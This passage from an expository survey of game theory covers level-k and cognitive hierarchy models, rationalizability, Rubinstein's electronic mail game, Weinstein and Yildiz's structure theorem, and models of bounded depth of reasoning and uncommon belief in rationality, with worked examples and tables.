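Bernheim's four-by-four game shows that the converse of the theorem is false. If Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to choose any of his four strategies, her expected payoffs from a1 to a4 are 2.25, 3.25, 2.25 and 2.5, so at level 1 she plays a2. By the same calculation, Bob plays b2. These two strategies form the equilibrium, so players at every higher level choose them too. Although a1, a3, b1 and b3 survive every round of deletion, no player above level 0 chooses them.

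Suppose instead that level 0 always plays a1 or b1. The levels then follow the same cycle as Cournot's process starting from a1 and b1, so no level plays the equilibrium. Schipper and Zhou use a similar cycle to point out another difference from rationalizability. Each round of deletion can only remove choices, while a higher level in the level-k model may return to a choice that lower levels had abandoned.

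### The cognitive hierarchy

A level-3 player in this model believes that everyone else is at level 2, which seems an odd thing for a thoughtful person to believe. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. If f(h) is the true share of level-h players, a level-k player believes that the share is

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)] for every h below k, and 0 for all other levels.

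She is right about the relative numbers of less sophisticated players but overlooks everyone at her own level or above. Camerer and colleagues assume that the true shares follow a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!,

so that a single number τ, the average level, describes the whole population.

Suppose τ is 1.5. There are then 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player, so a level-2 player thinks that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. In the guessing game, she expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of that, or 26.7. The table compares the two models, ignoring each player's own effect on the average.

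| Level | Share of players if τ = 1.5 | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, even the most sophisticated players never guess below about 22, because they expect some others to choose at random. The model's average guess is 33.5, close to what Nagel observed.

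For the same reason, the theorem about k-rationalizability doesn't extend to this model. If payoffs depend on closeness to the target, four rounds of deletion leave only guesses up to 19.8, but a level-4 player guesses 22.8. She best-responds to her beliefs, but she doesn't believe that everyone else is rational.

The model also makes predictions where rationalizability makes none. Suppose each player chooses High or Low. Low always yields 0.4, while High yields 1 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise. Both choices are rationalizable in a group of any size. With two players, a level-1 player expects 0.5 from High and chooses it, and so does every player at a higher level. With three, the chance that two random players both choose High is 1/4, so everyone above level 0 chooses Low. If τ is 1.5, the model predicts that 89 percent of players choose High in pairs and 89 percent choose Low in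 groups of three. In experiments, larger groups end up with Low more often.

In another game, players decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. The number who enter tends to rise with the room available, even though the players can't communicate. Daniel Kahneman wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". In the cognitive hierarchy model, level-1 players enter only if there is room for more than half the group, and higher-level players enter when they expect lower-level players to leave room.

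Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 samples of people playing guessing games and found a median of 1.61. The estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. They chose τ separately for each sample to match its average guess, so the close match between predicted and actual averages is weak evidence for the model. The model also roughly predicted how widely the guesses spread, which is better evidence. In other kinds of games, half of their 60 estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21, and they suggested using 1.5 to predict behaviour in new games.

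The model also predicts some games badly. In a guessing game with two players and a target of two thirds of the average, the lower number always wins, so everyone above level 0 should guess 0. That is 78 percent of players if τ is 1.5. But students at the California Institute of Technology guessed about 22 on average, and students at a nearby community college guessed 54. In three of Stahl and Wilson's games, many subjects chose an equilibrium strategy that no level reaches. The model fit those games best with τ set to 0, which treats everyone as choosing at random.

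### Where does the anchor come from?

The main criticism of level-k models is that their predictions depend heavily on the anchor, which the models don't explain. Schipper and Zhou prove that every rationalizable strategy is a level-1 choice for some anchor. For example, Ann's a1 in the four-by-four game is a level-1 choice if level 0 plays b3. An analyst who picks the anchor after seeing the data can therefore explain any rationalizable choice with one step of reasoning.

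The anchor also affects how sophisticated a player seems. Someone who guesses 33 in the guessing game is at level 1 if the anchor is 50, but at level 2 if it is 75.

Random choice is often a poor assumption about how level-0 players behave, so many modellers tailor level 0 to the game. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, object that a theory built this way explains little unless the same assumption about level 0 works across a reasonable range of games. The theory also becomes circular if level-0 players do some of the strategic thinking it is supposed to explain.

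They tested this with games in which two people each choose one of several boxes. In the first game, both win if they choose the same box, and in the second, both win if they choose different boxes. In the third, the seeker wins if both choose the same box, and the hider wins if they don't. The boxes differ only in their labels, one of which stands out, like "rude" next to "polite", "honest" and "friendly". A level-0 player doesn't think about strategy, and so should choose the same way in all three games.

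Hargreaves Heap and colleagues could infer level 0's behaviour from a game in which both players want to match. Every level above 0 then chooses whatever level 0 chooses most often, so players' choices reveal this anchor. If the anchor is the odd box, a level-1 seeker in a hide-and-seek game looks there and a level-1 hider avoids it. A level-2 hider also avoids it, expecting the seeker to look there. A level-3 hider chooses it, expecting the seeker to anticipate that the hider will avoid it and to look elsewhere.

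They followed these steps up to level 4 and found that, among equal numbers of hiders, seekers and players who want to differ, the odd box should attract at least a third of all choices. This should hold with either four or eight boxes, apart from an adjustment for mistakes. The choices of their 280 subjects gave little support to these predictions.

The experiment tests several assumptions together, so one could keep the level-k model and allow different anchors in different games. But an anchor that doesn't carry over from one game to another is only a way of fitting data. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also showed that researchers who search for a plausible level-k model of hide-and-seek are quite likely to find one that fits the data, even if the theory is false.

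Defenders of the model see level 0 as a player's naive first impression of what others will do, and think general principles of non-strategic behaviour should describe it. They can also point to the model's predictive success. If one fixed level-0 assumption predicts behaviour in many games, it is useful even without a deeper explanation.

*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) provides the strongest evidence for this reply. Wright and Leyton-Brown collected ten data sets on two-player games and used the same anchor, random choice, in all the level-based models. They estimated each model on one part of the data and tested it on another, so a model couldn't score well just by being flexible. Nash equilibrium predicted worse than the behavioural models.

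The best of the existing models was Stahl and Wilson's, which combines levels with a tendency to make cheap mistakes more often than costly ones. A player chooses strategy a with probability

e^(λu(a)) / Σ e^(λu(b)),

where u is expected utility and the sum runs over all the player's strategies b. If λ is 0, the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. Adding such mistakes improved the predictions, so limited reasoning seems to be only part of what these models capture.

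Other results make it harder to read the levels literally. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated that τ lies between 0.51 and 0.59, far below the recommended 1.5, which puts 55 to 60 percent of players at level 0. The cognitive hierarchy model can represent mistakes only as level-0 play, so many of these players may have reasoned but made mistakes. In Stahl and Wilson's model, too, the parameter values that predicted best didn't fit their intended meaning. The predictions support using a random anchor in this kind of game, but they are much weaker evidence that people reason a fixed number of steps from that anchor.

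### Levels in games played in stages

In a game with several stages, a level-2 player may see a move that no level-1 player would make. Schipper and Zhou's *strong level-k thinking* applies Battigalli's best rationalization principle to this case. The player assumes that her opponent has the highest level below her own that is consistent with the opponent's moves so far. If no level above 0 is consistent with them, she falls back on the anchor.

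A Battle of the Sexes with an outside option, like those they analyse, shows how much then depends on the anchor. Ann can stay out for a payoff of 3, or go in and play this game with Bob:

| | L | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **U** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Under Pearce's procedure, forward induction again leads Ann to go in and play U, and Bob to play L. But a level-1 Ann believes Bob is equally likely to play L or R, which gives U an expected payoff of only 2.5, so she stays out. If a level-2 Bob sees her go in, he can only suppose that she is choosing at random, and he plays R. Ann therefore stays out at every level.

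Now suppose staying out pays 2. A level-1 Ann goes in and plays U, so a level-2 Bob who sees her go in plays L. A level-2 Ann stays out because she expects a level-1 Bob to play R. From level 3 on, Ann goes in and plays U, and Bob plays L. This is also the prediction of Pearce's procedure for both payoffs. So in games with stages, unlike in simultaneous games, a level-k strategy need not survive k rounds of Pearce's deletion. Schipper and Zhou warn that small errors in measuring payoffs can therefore change the level-k prediction completely, since experimenters control how much money players receive but not how much they value each outcome.

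In the cognitive hierarchy model, players above level 0 never rule out a move, because they think the other player may be choosing at random. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin 2022) applies a version in which players revise their beliefs about each other's levels as they play. In one of the games, two people see each other's faces but not their own, and hear that at least one face is dirty. Anyone who sees a clean face should announce at once that their own is dirty. If both faces are dirty, nobody should speak in the first period, and both players should infer from the silence that their own face is dirty and say so in the second.

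A level-1 player learns nothing from the silence because she thinks the other player is acting at random. Players at higher levels do learn from it, and the higher their level, the sooner they tend to work out the truth. Lin reanalysed an earlier experiment on this game, with groups of two and three, and found that this version fitted the data significantly better than one in which players plan everything in advance and never revise their beliefs about each other's levels.

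## When very high orders of belief decide the outcome

Bernheim showed that stopping after enough rounds of reasoning makes little difference, but his result assumes that everyone knows the payoffs. When players are unsure of them, a doubt a thousand steps up the chain of beliefs about others' beliefs can determine what a rational player does.

We model this uncertainty by letting the payoffs depend on an unknown number θ. Ann's first-order belief is now about θ, her second-order belief also covers Bob's belief about θ, and so on. A type again represents a whole hierarchy of beliefs. We delete actions separately for each type. An action survives a round for one of Ann's types if it is a best response to some belief about θ, Bob's type and Bob's action. That belief must match her type's belief about θ and Bob's type, and it may assign to each of Bob's types only actions that survived the previous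 round. The actions that survive every round are *interim correlated rationalizable*, or simply rationalizable.

### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how much can depend on very high orders of belief. In the usual story, two generals, here called Ann and Bob, face an enemy who is equally likely to be strong or weak. Each general either attacks or holds back.

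| | Bob attacks | Bob holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann attacks** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| **Ann holds back** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, set θ at −2/5 if the enemy is strong and 2/5 if weak. If it were common knowledge between the generals that the enemy was weak, both actions would be rationalizable. Attacking would be a best response for a general who thought the other at least 60 percent likely to attack.

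But only Ann learns how strong the enemy is. If the enemy is weak, her computer sends Bob a message. His computer automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until the network loses a message, which happens with probability 1/2 each time. The generals can't influence this exchange, and each sees only the messages on their own computer.

If the enemy is strong, Ann holds back, because attacking gives her at most −0.4. If Bob receives no message, either the enemy is strong, which had probability 1/2, or the enemy is weak and the network lost Ann's message, which had probability 1/4. He therefore thinks the enemy is strong with probability 2/3. Attacking would give him at most 2/3 × (−1.4) + 1/3 × 0.4 = −0.8, so he holds back too.

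Suppose Ann sends a message and hears nothing. The network lost either her message or Bob's reply, and the first is twice as likely. So she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that Bob received nothing and will hold back. Attacking gives her at most 2/3 × (−0.6) + 1/3 × 0.4, or about −0.27, so she holds back. If Bob gets her message but no answer to his confirmation, he makes the same calculation about her, and so on. Holding back is the only rationalizable action, however many messages arrive.

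A more reliable network doesn't help. If it loses one message in a thousand, the exchange lasts about a thousand messages on average when the enemy is weak. But each general's last message still goes unanswered, and the network is slightly more likely to have lost that message than the reply, because a reply is sent only if the message arrived. Each general therefore thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to hold back, and any probability above 40 percent rules out attacking.

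In Rubinstein's original version, attacking a strong enemy together was also an equilibrium, though a worse one than holding back. Later authors made holding back dominant in that case, which simplifies the argument.

Rubinstein found it hard to imagine that generals who had exchanged many messages would still hold back. He suggested that the formal analysis goes wrong because "human beings do not use mathematical induction when reasoning". Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, cites an experiment by Colin Camerer that partly supports Rubinstein. Subjects playing a variant of the game at first coordinated on attacking after a certain number of messages, but as they repeated the game they needed more and more messages and eventually could no longer coordinate. Strzalecki notes that subjects in similar coordination games have behaved differently.

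### The structure theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz reverse Rubinstein's result by changing only the case in which Ann sends no message. Suppose that θ is then 6/5 instead of −2/5, so a general gets 1/5 even when attacking alone. Ann therefore attacks in that case, whatever Bob does. If Bob receives no message, he thinks there is a 2/3 probability that Ann sent none, so he attacks too. At each later step, a general thinks the other is at least 2/3 likely to attack, which is more than the required 60 percent. Attacking is therefore the only rationalizable action, however many messages arrive.

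After a long exchange, Ann's beliefs are the same in the two games up to dozens of orders. In both, she knows that θ is 2/5, knows that Bob knows it, and so on. Yet she must hold back in one game and attack in the other.

The *structure theorem* generalises this example. If an action is rationalizable for a type in a model with finitely many types and values of θ, then for every number k there is another type with almost the same first k orders of belief for which that action is the *only* rationalizable one. It remains the only one if the new type's beliefs change slightly.

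The theorem requires a *richness condition*, meaning that for every action, some possible value of θ makes it strictly dominant. In the generals' game, holding back is strictly dominant when θ = −2/5, and attacking is strictly dominant when θ = 6/5.

To see how the proof works, suppose Ann is certain that θ is 2/5. She can justify attacking by expecting Bob to attack. Now suppose she is also certain that Bob is certain that θ is 6/5. Her belief about θ hasn't changed, but she now has to expect Bob to attack, so she must attack too. Next, suppose Bob is certain that θ is 2/5 and that Ann is of this type. His first two orders of belief are the same as if θ = 2/5 were common knowledge, but he has to attack. Each further step makes one more order of belief match the common-knowledge case. If the chain starts instead with a player who is certain that θ is −2/5, everyone in it has to hold back.

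For games in general, Weinstein and Yildiz take a belief about θ and Bob's action that makes Ann's action her unique best response. They replace each of Bob's actions in this belief with a type of Bob, constructed in the previous step, for whom only that action is rationalizable. Ann's beliefs about Bob's types then determine what she expects him to do. If her action only ties for best, they first break the tie by giving slightly more probability to a value of θ that makes it dominant, so the first k orders match only approximately.

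Some players in the chains of certain beliefs above are wrong about each other, but the theorem doesn't depend on this. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that it also holds when players share a common prior, as they do in the electronic mail game.

### Choosing among rationalizable actions

When θ is 2/5, it is an equilibrium for both generals to attack and also for both to hold back. Attacking together is better for both, but holding back is safer. In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proposed a way to predict which equilibrium players will choose. In their model, each player observes θ with a small error. A general who observes a number below 0 holds back, and one who observes a number above 1 attacks. A general who observes a number just above 0 thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that the other observed a lower number and will hold back. Attacking then has an expected payoff of at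 most about −1/2, so this general holds back too. Repeating this reasoning rules out attacking for all observations below 1/2, and the reverse argument, starting from 1, rules out holding back for all those above 1/2.

This seems to favour holding back when θ is 2/5. But Weinstein and Yildiz point to an example by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin in which the players also see a public signal. If that signal is high enough, attacking becomes the only rationalizable action at the same θ, even though the players' private observations are almost exact. The equilibrium this method selects therefore depends on details of the players' information that a researcher may not be able to observe.

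Weinstein and Yildiz call a prediction *robust* if it holds in every model that matches the original closely enough up to some finite order of belief. They prove that the robust predictions of any refinement of equilibrium are exactly those that hold for all rationalizable strategies, so the refinement adds no robust predictions. In *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games* (2013), they extend this result to games without a last period. In a repeated game, a small change in beliefs can make almost any division of payoffs the only rationalizable one, as long as the players can achieve it and nobody gets less than they could secure alone.

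Penta (2013) objects that the richness condition makes this test of robustness unnecessarily demanding in many settings. For instance, if it is common knowledge that neither general can gain by attacking alone, attacking can never be the only rationalizable action, because each may expect the other to hold back.

Another response is to ask how likely the types that cause the problem are. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the generals commonly know the enemy is weak and a 99 percent chance that they are in the electronic mail game. The researcher then learns that Bob's first 20 orders of belief match common knowledge. In the electronic mail game, this happens only if the enemy is weak and 19 messages in a row get through, which has a probability of less than one in a million. The odds are now more than 10,000 to one in favour of common knowledge, so the researcher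 can reasonably use a refinement. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this kind of reasoning, but their theorem is meant for situations in which nobody knows such probabilities.

### Players whose beliefs run out

The structure theorem relies on changing beliefs at very high orders, so it assumes that players have such beliefs. Kets (2014) models players who don't in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*. In one example, an unknown state is high or low, and Bob has four types.

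| Bob's type | Thinks the state is | Thinks Ann thinks it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | High | High |
| 2 | High | Low |
| 3 | Low | High |
| 4 | Low | Low |

In an ordinary type structure, Ann would assign a probability to each of Bob's types. Here she can assign one only to types 1 and 2 together and to types 3 and 4 together, so she has a belief about what Bob thinks the state is, but none about what he thinks *she* thinks it is. If Bob attacks as type 1 and holds back as type 2, she can't calculate her expected payoff, whereas she could if she considered the two types equally likely. Ordinary type structures always allow Bob to use such strategies, and Kets shows that they therefore can't reproduce the behaviour of players like Ann in every game.

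*Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) combines players of every finite depth with players of unlimited depth. A player of depth 1 has beliefs only about θ and acts as if the other player might do anything. Suppose θ is either 2 or −1, and Ann considers the two equally likely. Attacking gives her an expected payoff of 1/2 if Bob attacks and −1/2 if he doesn't. So if she has depth 1, both attacking and not attacking are rationalizable. They remain so if her belief about θ changes slightly, and she has no higher-order beliefs to change.

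Suppose Bob has depth 2, has the same belief about θ, and is certain that Ann is of this type. Both actions are rationalizable for him too, and we can build a player of any finite depth in the same way. Both actions are also rationalizable for an Ann of unlimited depth who is certain that Bob has one of these finite-depth types, and for a Bob of unlimited depth who is certain that Ann is of that unlimited-depth type. Repeating this step gives players who are certain that the others have unlimited depth, certain that the others are certain of it, and so on up to any finite order we choose. Both actions are still rationalizable for these players, and remain so after any sufficiently small change in their beliefs.

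In the electronic mail game, a player at the remote end of the chain has a dominant action, which leaves everyone else with only one choice, but in this example that player might do anything, so everyone else has two. Heifetz and Kets also construct a model of Carlsson and van Damme's game with small errors in which both actions are robustly rationalizable for almost every observation between 0 and 1, so the argument for holding back when θ is 2/5 fails.

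In some models of this kind, every strict equilibrium, in which each player has a unique best response, is provably robust. A researcher can then use a refinement to choose among these equilibria, and needs to because robustness alone doesn't select one. Heifetz later showed in *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* (2019) that even an "extremely remote rumor" of finite depth is enough to make multiplicity robust.

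These results depend on what counts as a small change. Heifetz and Kets treat a player whose beliefs stop at order 3 as clearly different from one who has the same first three orders but continues to order 4. An observer can tell them apart by checking for a fourth-order belief. But an observer who could check only three orders couldn't rule out that the second player is one of Weinstein and Yildiz's types with a single rationalizable action.

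### When confidence in the other's reasoning fades

Strzalecki applies limited reasoning to the electronic mail game. Suppose level-0 generals always attack. A level-1 general then attacks on learning that the enemy is weak, while a level-2 general has to worry that the other general hasn't learned it yet. With the payoffs above, a level-k general attacks once their computer has sent or received at least k messages, so higher-level generals need longer exchanges. But if even the highest-level generals expect enough of the others to be at low levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy model, the same finite number of messages is enough for generals of every level to attack.

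Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information*, keep the depth of reasoning unlimited but let players doubt each other's rationality. Suppose each general is 90 percent sure that the other is rational, 90 percent sure that the other is 90 percent sure of this, and so on. When Ann's first message goes unanswered, she now thinks Bob will hold back with probability at least 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, which is still above 0.4, so she holds back. The next step, in which Bob reasons about Ann, uses the same numbers. The doubts don't accumulate, because a rational general who thinks the other is likely enough to hold back will certainly hold back too.

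The result changes if confidence falls at higher orders. If it starts at 90 percent and falls by a tenth of its value at each order, it drops below 40 percent at the ninth. A general who has exchanged enough messages can then no longer rule out that the other will attack, so attacking becomes rationalizable again. Germano and colleagues prove for a broad class of games that Weinstein and Yildiz's discontinuity remains if confidence stays close enough to certainty at every order, and disappears if confidence falls towards zero.

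A remote doubt is enough in Heifetz and Kets's example because the doubt is complete, with the chain of beliefs ending at a player who might do anything. A 10 percent doubt at every order isn't enough for Germano and colleagues, since it never grows and even very remote beliefs continue to restrict what players do. Weinstein and Yildiz rule out both kinds of doubt by assuming that players are certain, at every order, that everyone is rational and has unlimited depth.

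Their theorem is therefore a problem for refinements mainly where players might trust each other's reasoning through very many steps. Nagel's first-time players showed little sign of such trust, but after practising, Camerer's subjects behaved more as if they had it.

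## Players who reason to different depths

A player can do worse by trusting the other's reasoning. BP-rationalizability assumes that Ann expects Bob to follow every deduction to its end and thinks he expects the same of her. If Bob stops after a step or two, and Ann has good reason to think so, her best choice may be one that iterated deletion removes.

### The undercutting game

Brandenburger and colleagues use a larger version of the earlier three-number undercutting game. Ann and Bob each name a whole number from 1 to 10. A player scores 1 point for naming exactly one less than the other player, or for naming 1 when the other player also names 1, and scores 0 otherwise. So naming 3 scores only against 4, while naming 1 scores against both 1 and 2.

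As in the three-number version, each round of deletion removes the highest number left, so after nine rounds only 1 remains.

Suppose Bob thinks Ann will name 5, roughly the average of the ten numbers, and therefore names 4. In the level-k model, he is a level-1 player with an anchor of 5. If Ann knows this, she names 3 and gets a payoff of 1. Naming 1, the rationalizable choice, would get her nothing.

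Naming 3 can be Ann's better choice even if she isn't certain that Bob will name 4. If Bob names 4 with probability p and otherwise reasons all the way to 1, then 3 has an expected payoff of p and 1 has an expected payoff of 1 − p. Ann should therefore name 3 if p is above one half.

If Bob reasons without limit, he would also think about shallow players, and so might not name 1. This doesn't strengthen the case for the rationalizable choice. Suppose more than half the people Ann might meet name 4, and the rest reason without limit. Only 3 pays against 4, so 3 has an expected payoff above one half. Any other number can pay only against the minority, so its expected payoff is below one half. Unlimited reasoners who know these proportions therefore all name 3, whatever they believe about each other.

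The example depends on the anchor. If Bob thinks Ann picks one of the ten numbers at random, naming 1 earns a payoff in two cases out of ten, and no other number does so in more than one. He then names 1 after one step of reasoning, and the difference in depth does no harm.

### Why Bob might stop

Bob's choice of 4 doesn't show why he stopped after one step. He may be unable to go further, or he may be able to but doubt that Ann will. He may also be unable to represent a player who reasons further than he does.

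Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, give each player two limits to separate inability to reason further from doubt about the other player's rationality. A player's cognitive bound is how many steps of "I think that you think" she can follow. Her rationality bound, which may be lower, is how far she reasons about the other player's rationality. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, point out that researchers typically attribute departures from common belief in rationality to limited ability. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri instead wrote in a 2013 survey that people stop early mainly because they think others will go no further. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, found that people differ in how far they reason. She classified 93 percent of her subjects as rational, but only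 71 percent as both rational and believing that others are.

Why Bob stopped reasoning matters when he learns something new about Ann. If he stopped because he doubted her reasoning, hearing that she has studied the game should make him name a lower number. If he can't reason another step himself, the news is of little use to him.

If Bob cannot represent a player who reasons more deeply than he does, he has to treat her as someone shallower because, as Strzalecki explains, predicting her would take more steps than he has available. But if he realises that Ann is cleverer and that he can't work out what she will do, he might instead treat her choice as random. He would then name 1, the same number as a player who expects unlimited reasoning from everyone.

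In *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, a player's beliefs about others' beliefs can stop at some order, and the player has no opinion about questions beyond it. The shallow player in Strzalecki's model does have an opinion about such questions, though it may be wrong.

### Depth and beliefs about depth

Strzalecki gives each player a *cognitive type*, which consists of a bound on the player's reasoning and a belief about the other players' cognitive types. The belief must give probability 1 to types with lower bounds than the player's own. A player with bound 0 may do anything, and all other players best-respond to their own beliefs.

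The classic level-k model is the special case in which everyone is certain that the others' bounds are one lower than their own. In the cognitive hierarchy, everyone has the same view of the relative numbers of lower types. Strzalecki's model also allows two players with the same bound to hold different beliefs about the others' bounds. Suppose players with bound 0 name 5, and Ann has bound 5. If she is certain that Bob has bound 0, she names 4. If she is certain that he has bound 1, she names 3. With either belief, she would make the same choice if her bound were 50.

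Once we fix what players with bound 0 do, we can work out everyone else's choices in order of increasing bound. Strzalecki calls the result a *cognitive equilibrium*. It resembles Nash equilibrium in that players are right about what each type does, but they may be wrong about which type they are facing.

His other solution concept, *cognitive rationalizability*, has no anchor and lets players with bound 0 do anything. If everyone is certain that the others are exactly one step below them, players with bound k are left with the strategies that survive k rounds of deletion. If everyone continues to think that very shallow players are fairly common, deletion slows down, and even the deepest players may keep strategies that are not rationalizable.

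In the undercutting game, elimination stops almost at once. If every player thinks there is at least a 1/9 chance that the other has bound 0, Ann can justify naming 9 however deeply she reasons. She can believe that players with bound 0 name 10 and that the others spread their choices evenly over 1 and 3 to 9, in which case no number has a higher expected payoff than 9. All of 1 to 9 therefore survive at every depth. This condition is easily met in the cognitive hierarchy with an average level of 1.5, where nobody thinks the share of level-0 players is below 22 percent.

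Doubts about rationality weaken the prediction more here than in the electronic mail game. Suppose Ann and Bob are each 90 percent sure that the other is rational, at every order of belief. Naming 9 then has an expected payoff of at most 0.1, while choosing at random from 1 to 8 has an expected payoff of at least 0.9/8, or about 0.11. The same comparison eliminates the next-highest number in each later round until only 1 remains. If they are only 88 percent sure, these bounds become 0.12 and 0.11, and deletion stops after the first round.

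Strzalecki also adds generals whose depth of reasoning is unlimited. Attacking is worthwhile only if the other general is at least two thirds likely to attack. His result that generals of every level can attack after the same finite number of messages also holds for the unlimited generals, as long as they make up less than a third of the population and know how common they are. Like the players who name 3 in the undercutting game, they depart from the rationalizable choice because they know what kinds of players they face.

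### Who believes whom to be rational

With three or more players, Ann may trust Bob's reasoning but not Carol's. In *Uncommon Belief in Rationality*, Shi and Naumov (2024) draw such beliefs as a graph. An arrow from Ann to Bob means that Ann believes Bob is rational, and a path from Ann to Bob to Carol means that Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol is rational. If Ann is wrong about Bob, the graph contains a second Bob who exists only in her beliefs.

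Deletion then runs separately at each point of the graph. In each round, a player assumes that everyone her arrows point to will play a strategy that survived the previous round, and that everyone else may play any strategy. Shi and Naumov call the surviving strategies *doxastically rationalisable*, from the Greek word for belief.

In one example, two adults and a child each name a whole number from 1 to 10, and each wants their number to be as close as possible to two thirds of the average of the other two.

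| What they believe | Each adult may name | The child may name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three are rational, with common belief in this | 1 | 1 |
| The adults trust each other's reasoning, and the child is irrational | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| The adults wrongly think the child is irrational, and she knows it | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| The adults wrongly think the child is irrational, and she doesn't notice | 1 to 5 | 1 |

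If an adult thinks the child may name any number up to 10 and the other adult any number up to t, the adult's target is at most (t + 10)/3. The first round of deletion leaves the adults with numbers up to 7. In the second round the highest possible target is 5.67, which leaves numbers up to 6, and in the third it is 5.33, which leaves numbers up to 5. The highest possible target is then exactly 5, so deletion stops.

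The child in the third row knows that the adults name at most 5, so her target is at most 3.33. The child in the fourth row is just as clever, but she wrongly believes that the adults respect her reasoning. If both adults name 4, her target is 2.67, so she should name 3, but her reasoning leads her to name 1.

Shi and Naumov prove that two players have the same surviving strategies in every game exactly when they have the same chains of beliefs about who is rational. They use this result to reduce any graph of these beliefs to the smallest one that gives the same predictions.

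The model applies more narrowly than its generality suggests. Belief in someone's rationality is all or nothing, so Ann can't be 60 percent sure that Bob is rational. A player without an arrow pointing to her may do anything, so the model can't represent a Bob who predictably expects 5. Shi and Naumov also delete only strategies that a single other strategy dominates. This removes nothing in the undercutting game, because 10 is dominated only by a mixture. Even if we allow mixtures, an Ann who believes that Bob is rational, but nothing further, can only rule out 9 and 10. Doubts about rationality allow more choices, while predicting 3 requires a specific belief about where Bob's reasoning starts.

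### What an anchor adds

Level-k models supply such a starting point. Brandenburger and colleagues put an anchor into a type structure and examined what follows from the usual conditions on rationality.

Their *1-types* have the anchor as their first-order belief. In the undercutting game with an anchor of 5, every 1-type is certain that the other player will name 5. A *2-type* is certain that the other player is a 1-type, a *3-type* is certain that the other player is a 2-type, and so on. Every type in the structure belongs to at least one of these groups. The structure is *complete* if the anchor is the only restriction on beliefs, so that for every belief about the other players' strategies and k-types, some (k + 1)-type holds it.

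Brandenburger and colleagues prove that these restrictions don't narrow the prediction. In a complete structure of this kind, the strategies compatible with rationality and (m − 1)-th order belief in rationality are exactly the m-rationalizable ones, just as they are when there is no anchor.

This happens because a 2-type of Ann has to think that Bob expects 5, but she may think anything about what he will do. One 2-type is certain that Bob expects 5 and that he will name 10 anyway. That would be irrational of him, but naming 9 is a rational response for her. In the same way, we can justify every number from 1 to 9 with some 2-type.

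To justify 8, we need a type of Ann that also believes Bob is rational. We take a 3-type who is certain that Bob will name 9 and that he is the 2-type just described. Naming 9 is rational for that Bob, so 8 is compatible with rationality and belief in rationality. A 4-type who expects 8 from this 3-type can justify 7 with one more order of belief, and so on. Each extra order removes one number from the top, as ordinary deletion does. Every chain includes the anchor at its far end, where it belongs to someone who ignores it when choosing.

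We can recover level-k behaviour by considering the groups separately and imposing stronger conditions on the higher ones. A rational 1-type names 4. A 2-type who is rational and believes that Bob is rational must expect him to name 4, and so names 3. Brandenburger and colleagues prove that this approach always recovers level-k behaviour in a complete structure. But epistemic game theorists normally impose the same condition on all types. Brandenburger and colleagues warn that researchers who are allowed to fit the conditions to the beliefs could justify any solution concept.

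The groups also overlap. A type of Ann may be certain that Bob will name 5 and that he is a 2-type. She is then both a 1-type and a 3-type, so we can't say how many steps of reasoning her beliefs contain. A complete structure always has such types.

Leaving types out can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the anchor is 10, and Ann's only 2-type is certain that Bob will name 10. This type cannot believe that Bob is rational, so nobody passes the test for level 2, although a level-2 player would name 8. Brandenburger and colleagues also tried two weaker versions of completeness, but neither guarantees exactly the level-k choices. A researcher could always build a structure that does, but only by using the level-k solution, so the structure could not explain why people play that way.

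The theorem limits what an experimenter can learn from a choice. Bob's 4 looks like one step of reasoning from 5, but it survives six rounds of deletion. He could name 4 because he expects Ann to name 5, and he could expect that because he thinks she expects him to name 6, and so on up to 10. That chain contains six rational players in a row. The same problem affects Nagel's guessing game, so a count of level-1 and level-2 guesses there doesn't show how many people believe that others are rational. Brandenburger and colleagues show that these results also hold for players whose beliefs stop at a finite order.

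### Writing depth into the game

Liu (2024) argued that the cognitive hierarchy and epistemic game theory only seem incompatible, because people use a player's "level" to mean either how far the player reasons or what the player believes about others. Liu and Ziegler include both in a model, writing n for the rounds of reasoning and k for the player's type.

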